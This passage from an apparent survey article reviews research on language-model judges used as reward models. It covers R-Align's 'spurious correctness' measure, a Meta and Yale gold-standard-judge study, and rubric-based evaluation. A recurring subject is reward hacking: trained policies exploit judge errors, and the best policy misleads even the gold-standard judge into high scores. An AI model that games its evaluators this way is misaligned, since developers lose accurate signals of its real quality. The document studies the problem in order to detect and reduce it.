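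*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a judge learns from one distribution of answers but the optimized policy produces a different one, so a judge that predicts well on the first may not predict well on the second. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three studies in which more accurate reward models did not always train better policies. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones.

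Accuracy still matters to some extent, as Malik and colleagues report that scores on RewardBench 2 correlate highly with how well a judge works in practice. However, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *R-Align* that the benchmark predicted results well for best-of-n selection but often failed to for reinforcement learning. This difference is to be expected, because best-of-n selection leaves the policy unchanged and gives it only n chances to produce an answer the judge overrates.

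### Two judges with equal accuracy

Lai and colleagues began with RRM-32B, an open judge model that another team had trained by reinforcement learning to predict verdicts, and Qwen3-14B, an open general-purpose model less than half its size. The two were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3 (74.7% for RRM-32B, 74.1% for Qwen3-14B), RewardBench 2 (88.5% and 87.9%) and the human-preference part of PPE (65.1% and 65.2%). The RewardBench 2 figures are higher than those in the official ranking because the researchers split each item into separate pairs.

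Each model then supplied the rewards for training a Qwen3-8B policy, with all other settings the same. The rewards rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on a set of outside tests, but the test scores of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

The two judges differed in their critiques. Lai and colleagues use the term "spurious correctness" for a correct verdict with an unsound critique, and they measure it as a share of the correct verdicts:

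spurious correctness = correct verdicts whose critiques fail / all correct verdicts

A second measure, the F-Score (unrelated to F1), is the share of all examples on which both the verdict and the critique pass. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with failing critiques (spurious correctness), compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. RRM-32B's F-Score was therefore 0.747 × 0.41, or 30.6%, and Qwen3-14B's was 44.5%. The gap in spurious correctness was similar on RewardBench 2 (36.7% for RRM-32B and 20.1% for Qwen3-14B) and wider on PPE (62.4% and 36.9%).

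### How R-Align grades a critique

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference critique for every pair. For HelpSteer3, it merged the annotators' comments into one critique. RewardBench 2 and PPE have no such comments, so Gemini wrote hinted critiques, for which it was told which answer had won and had to justify the result.

To grade a judge's critique, Gemini picks out the decisive reasons in the reference and checks whether the critique names them. In the paper's example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. Answer A sympathizes and gives practical advice in a bulleted list, while answer B makes a clinical remark about anxiety. A critique that favors A for its bullet points fails, because the decisive reason in the reference is A's sympathy. Vague praise, such as calling one answer "more detailed", also fails.

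People also graded 53 of Qwen3-14B's critiques, and Gemini's grades had an F1 score of 0.90 against theirs. This is evidence that Gemini matches critiques to references well, but the comparison doesn't test the references, because people used the same ones as Gemini.

Gemini 3 Pro was also tested as a judge, and its critiques failed least often by a wide margin. Its spurious correctness was 5.6% on HelpSteer3, compared with 11.7% for the runner-up, OpenAI's GPT-5 in thinking mode. On PPE it was only 1.6%, although Gemini's verdicts there were less accurate than Qwen3-14B's. Gemini was being compared with its own reasoning, so its low rates are weak evidence that the references capture reasons other strong models would also give. GPT-5's low rate is better evidence because that model comes from another company. Lai and colleagues make this argument when discussing whether one reference can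 be fair to other valid reasons.

### What each reward did to the critiques

The researchers trained judges from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with two rewards, the usual verdict-only reward and the R-Align reward, which is 1 only if the verdict is correct and the critique passes. Calling Gemini for every rollout would have been too expensive, so GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, graded the critiques during training. As a judge on HelpSteer3, GPT-OSS-120B had a spurious correctness of 37.9%, but with a reference to compare against, it agreed fairly well with Gemini's grading (F1 of 0.84).

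| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 | On RewardBench 2 | On PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 72.9% | 45.8% | 24.6% | 45.2% |
| 8B, verdict-only reward | 72.9% | 44.6% | 25.9% | 47.4% |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 21.7% | 34.9% |
| 14B, untrained | 74.1% | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| 14B, verdict-only reward | 75.5% | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 14.6% | 26.9% |

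Verdict-only training made the larger judge's critiques 7 to 9 points worse on all three benchmarks. The smaller judge hardly changed, and on HelpSteer3 it improved slightly. R-Align reduced spurious correctness for both judges on every benchmark without lowering their accuracy.

Spurious correctness can also rise in 8-billion-parameter judges, despite the smaller judge's result. In *RightDiff*, Chen and colleagues later measured it with references from a different model, Qwen3.7-Max. On pairs from HelpSteer3, verdict-only reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 74.5% to 75.1% and spurious correctness from 10.8% to 22.5%. In a separate test, spurious correctness in an 8B judge rose from 11.5% to 21.6%, and its accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 73.5% to 71.8%. These judges had first learned to imitate a teacher's evaluations, so their critiques probably started out better than those of the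 untrained Qwen3-8B and had more room to get worse.

### What each judge did to its policy

Lai and colleagues used all six judges to train policies from Qwen3-8B. The judge compared each of the policy's answers with an answer from another model, and the policy earned 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An answer much longer than the other model's also earned −1, which removed the incentive to pad.

The policies were then evaluated on eight tests. Five, on mathematics, science, code and instruction following, have answers that a program can check. Language models score the other three (WildBench, Arena-Hard v2 and MultiChallenge), which cover general requests and long conversations. The table averages the published scores for each group.

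| Judge used in training | Five checkable tests | Three tests scored by language models | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 57.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| 8B, untrained | 57.2 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdict-only reward | 53.7 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 55.4 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 56.0 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdict-only reward | 55.8 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 57.0 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

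At both sizes, the R-Align judge produced a policy about 2 points better than the verdict-only judge did. In the Qwen team's comparison on Arena-Hard, the verdict-only judge also produced the worse policy. A more accurate judge does not always produce a better policy. At 8B, verdict-only training raised the judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the policy trained with that judge scored half a point lower than the one trained with the untrained judge.

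All the improvement over the original policy came from the tests that language models score. On the tests with checkable answers, every trained policy did worse than the original. Lai and colleagues regard such declines as a well-known side effect of training on preferences. The decline was smaller with R-Align than with the verdict-only reward, but among the 8B judges, the untrained one led to the smallest decline.

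R-Align's advantage wasn't uniform either. The policy trained with the 8B R-Align judge scored lower than the verdict-only judge's policy on IFBench, a test of instruction following (26.9 against 30.3), and on MultiChallenge (51.7 against 55.0). Its lead of 5.9 points on the 2025 AIME amounts to fewer than two of the 30 problems. The paper gives no error margins for these scores, so a gap of 2 points in the overall average could be partly due to chance.

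### A correlation based on seven judges

According to the paper, a judge's F-Score, unlike its accuracy, predicts the quality of its policy. On HelpSteer3, the judge's F-Score had a correlation of 0.95 with its policy's average score, compared with 0.37 for accuracy. The correlations were 0.92 and 0.38 on RewardBench 2, and 0.96 and 0.22 on PPE.

This calculation seems to include only seven judges, the six in the table and RRM-32B, so one unusual judge can change the result. RRM-32B is very unusual because it was reasonably accurate but had the lowest F-Score, and its policy collapsed. Without RRM-32B, the published scores for HelpSteer3 give a correlation of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the F-Score. On the other two benchmarks, the correlation for accuracy rises to about 0.65 and the correlation for the F-Score stays above 0.8.

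The F-Score therefore still predicts policy quality better on all three benchmarks, but accuracy also predicts it fairly well among these six related judges. The large gap between the two metrics in the paper comes mostly from one judge with accurate verdicts and poor critiques. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this problem. Estimating how common such judges are would require many more judges from different developers.

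Another reason for caution is that the F-Score depends on Gemini. R-Align judges learned from Gemini's references, and the F-Score measures how well their critiques match such references. The verdict-only judges had no comparable help from a stronger model, so some of the policies' improvement may come from what the R-Align judges learned from Gemini about what makes an answer good.

### Other tests that score judges by their policies

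Two other judges trained with supervised critiques also led to good policies. Chen and colleagues used the judges from *RightDiff* and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* to choose preference pairs, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on those pairs with DPO. The policy's average score on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval rose from 40.3 to 48.7 with the 8B judge from *RightDiff* and to 48.8 with the other 8B judge. A Skywork scalar judge raised it to 47.1.

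In the same experiments, ArmoRM, a scalar judge, averaged 79.1% on RewardBench and RM-Bench, and its policy scored 42.2. The 4B judge from *RightDiff* had nearly the same average, 79.5%, but its policy scored 47.1. However, neither paper trains a policy with a verdict-only version of its own judge, so the gains can't be attributed to critique supervision. DPO is also a less demanding test than reinforcement learning, because the policy doesn't keep generating new answers in response to the judge's scores.

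Zhang and colleagues used prompted judges to train policies with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and measured the quality of both the judgments and the policies. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, asking for a rating from 0 to 10 on each criterion instead of true or false made the verdicts less accurate in all four settings. Yet the ratings led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because ratings produce fewer ties, so GRPO can learn from more groups of answers.

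The position of the critique also seemed to matter. In 12 of 16 settings, policies did best when the judge gave its verdict before its critique. The advantage was clearest with a weak 3-billion-parameter judge, whose critiques may have misled it when they came first. But asking for a verdict with no critique gave the best policy in only three settings. This is hard to explain, since a critique written after the verdict can't have influenced the reward. The difference must come from the wording of the prompts or from chance.

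### A gold-standard judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a March 2026 study by researchers at Meta and Yale, compares ways of training a judge under tighter control. A strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, serves as the "gold-standard" judge, supplying the labels for training smaller judges and later scoring the policies trained with those judges. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes an earlier experiment of this kind by Gao and colleagues, who measured how far scores from the reward model used in training rose above those from a separate reference model.

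The gap between the training judge's scores and the gold-standard judge's scores is informative because it changes during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) notes that a constant bias would only shift a judge's whole score curve up or down. If the training judge's scores rise while the gold-standard judge's scores fall, the policy must be learning something that only the training judge rewards.

The gold-standard judge scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. The Meta and Yale researchers used these scores to train Qwen3 models in three ways:

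- Some judges learned by supervised fine-tuning to output the score alone.
- Some learned by reinforcement learning alone to reason and then give a score, with a reward that depended only on how close the score was to the label.
- Some first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning and scores, a process called distillation, and then went through the same reinforcement learning.

The reward in reinforcement learning was 1 minus the squared error divided by 81, so a score off by 3 still earned 0.89. For the distilled judges, this stage mainly fixed formatting, reducing malformed outputs from between 5% and 10% to below 1%. These judges therefore learned their way of reasoning mostly through imitation.

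The researchers trained policies from one Llama and two Qwen models for up to 1,200 steps. A run took about 120 hours on 32 GPUs, and the reasoning judges needed another 32 GPUs. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge (Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance) and how the gold-standard scores of the policies trained with it changed.

| Training of the judge | Size | Agreement | Policies' gold-standard scores |
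|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 14B | 87.82 | Rose, then fell |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4B | 85.10 | Reward hacking, as with scores only |
| Reinforcement learning only | 8B | 85.99 | Reward hacking, as with scores only |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 4B | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 8B | 89.34 | Kept rising |

Each of these policies eventually earned nearly the highest possible reward from the judge that trained it. Only the policies trained with distilled judges also kept scoring well with the gold-standard judge. Agreement with the gold-standard judge doesn't explain the difference, because the 4B distilled judge and the 8B judge trained by reinforcement learning alone agreed with it almost equally, and the 14B score-only judge agreed with it more than either.

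Larger score-only judges raised the peak and delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the original policy didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested. Imitating the gold-standard judge's reasoning didn't always prevent the decline. Policies trained with a 1.7B distilled judge also declined, though less severely than those trained with a score-only judge of the same size.

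The same contrast appeared when the judges compared pairs of answers. An 8B distilled judge agreed with the gold-standard judge on 94.8% of pairs, and a score-only one agreed on 90.0%. Again, only the policy trained with the distilled judge kept improving when scored by the gold-standard judge. The researchers ran only this one small test because comparing every pair of rollouts made training about six times slower.

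### Rubrics and longer reasoning

To test whether the distilled judges did better only because they learned what to look for from the gold-standard judge's reasoning, the researchers had the gold-standard judge write a rubric for every prompt. They gave the rubrics to a 14B score-only judge, both during its training and while it scored the policies. Its agreement rose to 89.72, slightly above the 8B distilled judge's, but the policies trained against it still ended in reward hacking, which suggests that a list of criteria didn't replace working through each answer.

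In another experiment, the researchers varied the length of the reasoning by distilling a separate 8B judge from GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort.

| Effort | Average length of the judge's reasoning | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.88 |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 85.99 |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.34 |

Policies trained with the low-effort judge reached high training rewards sooner, and their gold-standard scores worsened more. The medium-effort judge produced better policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they didn't match those trained with the high-effort judge. Since agreement rose with reasoning length, the experiment can't separate the benefit of longer reasoning from that of more accurate scores.

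### When the gold-standard judge is wrong too

The researchers read the best-scoring policy's responses and found that they had scored well by misleading the gold-standard judge as well. The scores therefore don't show that the policy had become more useful.

A score-only judge makes mistakes, most of which the gold-standard judge doesn't share. When a policy exploits those mistakes, the two judges' scores diverge and the developer can see the problem. A distilled judge has learned the gold-standard judge's way of reasoning, including its mistakes, so a policy that exploits a shared mistake gets high scores from both and no gap appears. The main result, that distilled judges were better copies of their teacher, therefore also means that they pass the teacher's weaknesses on to the policy.

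The timing fits this account. The gold-standard scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then climbed much faster. The researchers take the jump as a sign that the policies had found an effective strategy by then. The earlier, slower gains may have been ordinary improvement, but the researchers did not measure the policies independently during training.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the same weakness as GPT-OSS-120B. When GPT-4.1 judged the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, the policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3, though it had started as a far weaker model than either. Policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower there. A high Arena-Hard score after training against a judge is weak evidence of quality unless someone also reads the answers, and this applies to the Qwen team's gains and to R-Align's.

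The study supports a narrower conclusion about critique supervision than its main comparison suggests. The policies could exploit judges trained on verdict labels, whether or not those judges wrote out their reasoning. Training judges to imitate a teacher's reasoning brought the policies closer to what the teacher rates highly, which helps only as far as the teacher is right. This result doesn't conflict with TIR-Judge's success without a teacher, because that success was in benchmark accuracy. Repeating the experiment with one model as the teacher and an unrelated one as the gold-standard judge would show how much of the distilled judges' advantage comes from resembling the evaluator.

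### Checking policies with several judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores policies with three frontier judges from different model families to reduce dependence on any one evaluator. Using stronger judges in training made policies exploit judge errors much less but didn't eliminate the exploitation. Some failures came from the rubric rather than the judge. When a rubric left out important faults, judges that followed it preferred the trained policy, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model.

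A panel helps when its members make different mistakes, so it would help less against a policy like the one in the Meta and Yale study, whose outputs misled two different OpenAI models. Tests that a program can check avoid this problem because they don't rely on a judge's opinion. On R-Align's five checkable tests, the policies trained with supervised critiques scored 1.7 and 1.2 points higher than those trained with verdict-only judges. That advantage is much smaller than the paper's Arena-Hard results suggest, but it is harder to attribute to misled judges. For open-ended answers, people could compare the two kinds of policy without knowing which judge had trained each one. Neither R-Align nor the Meta and Yale study includes such a comparison.
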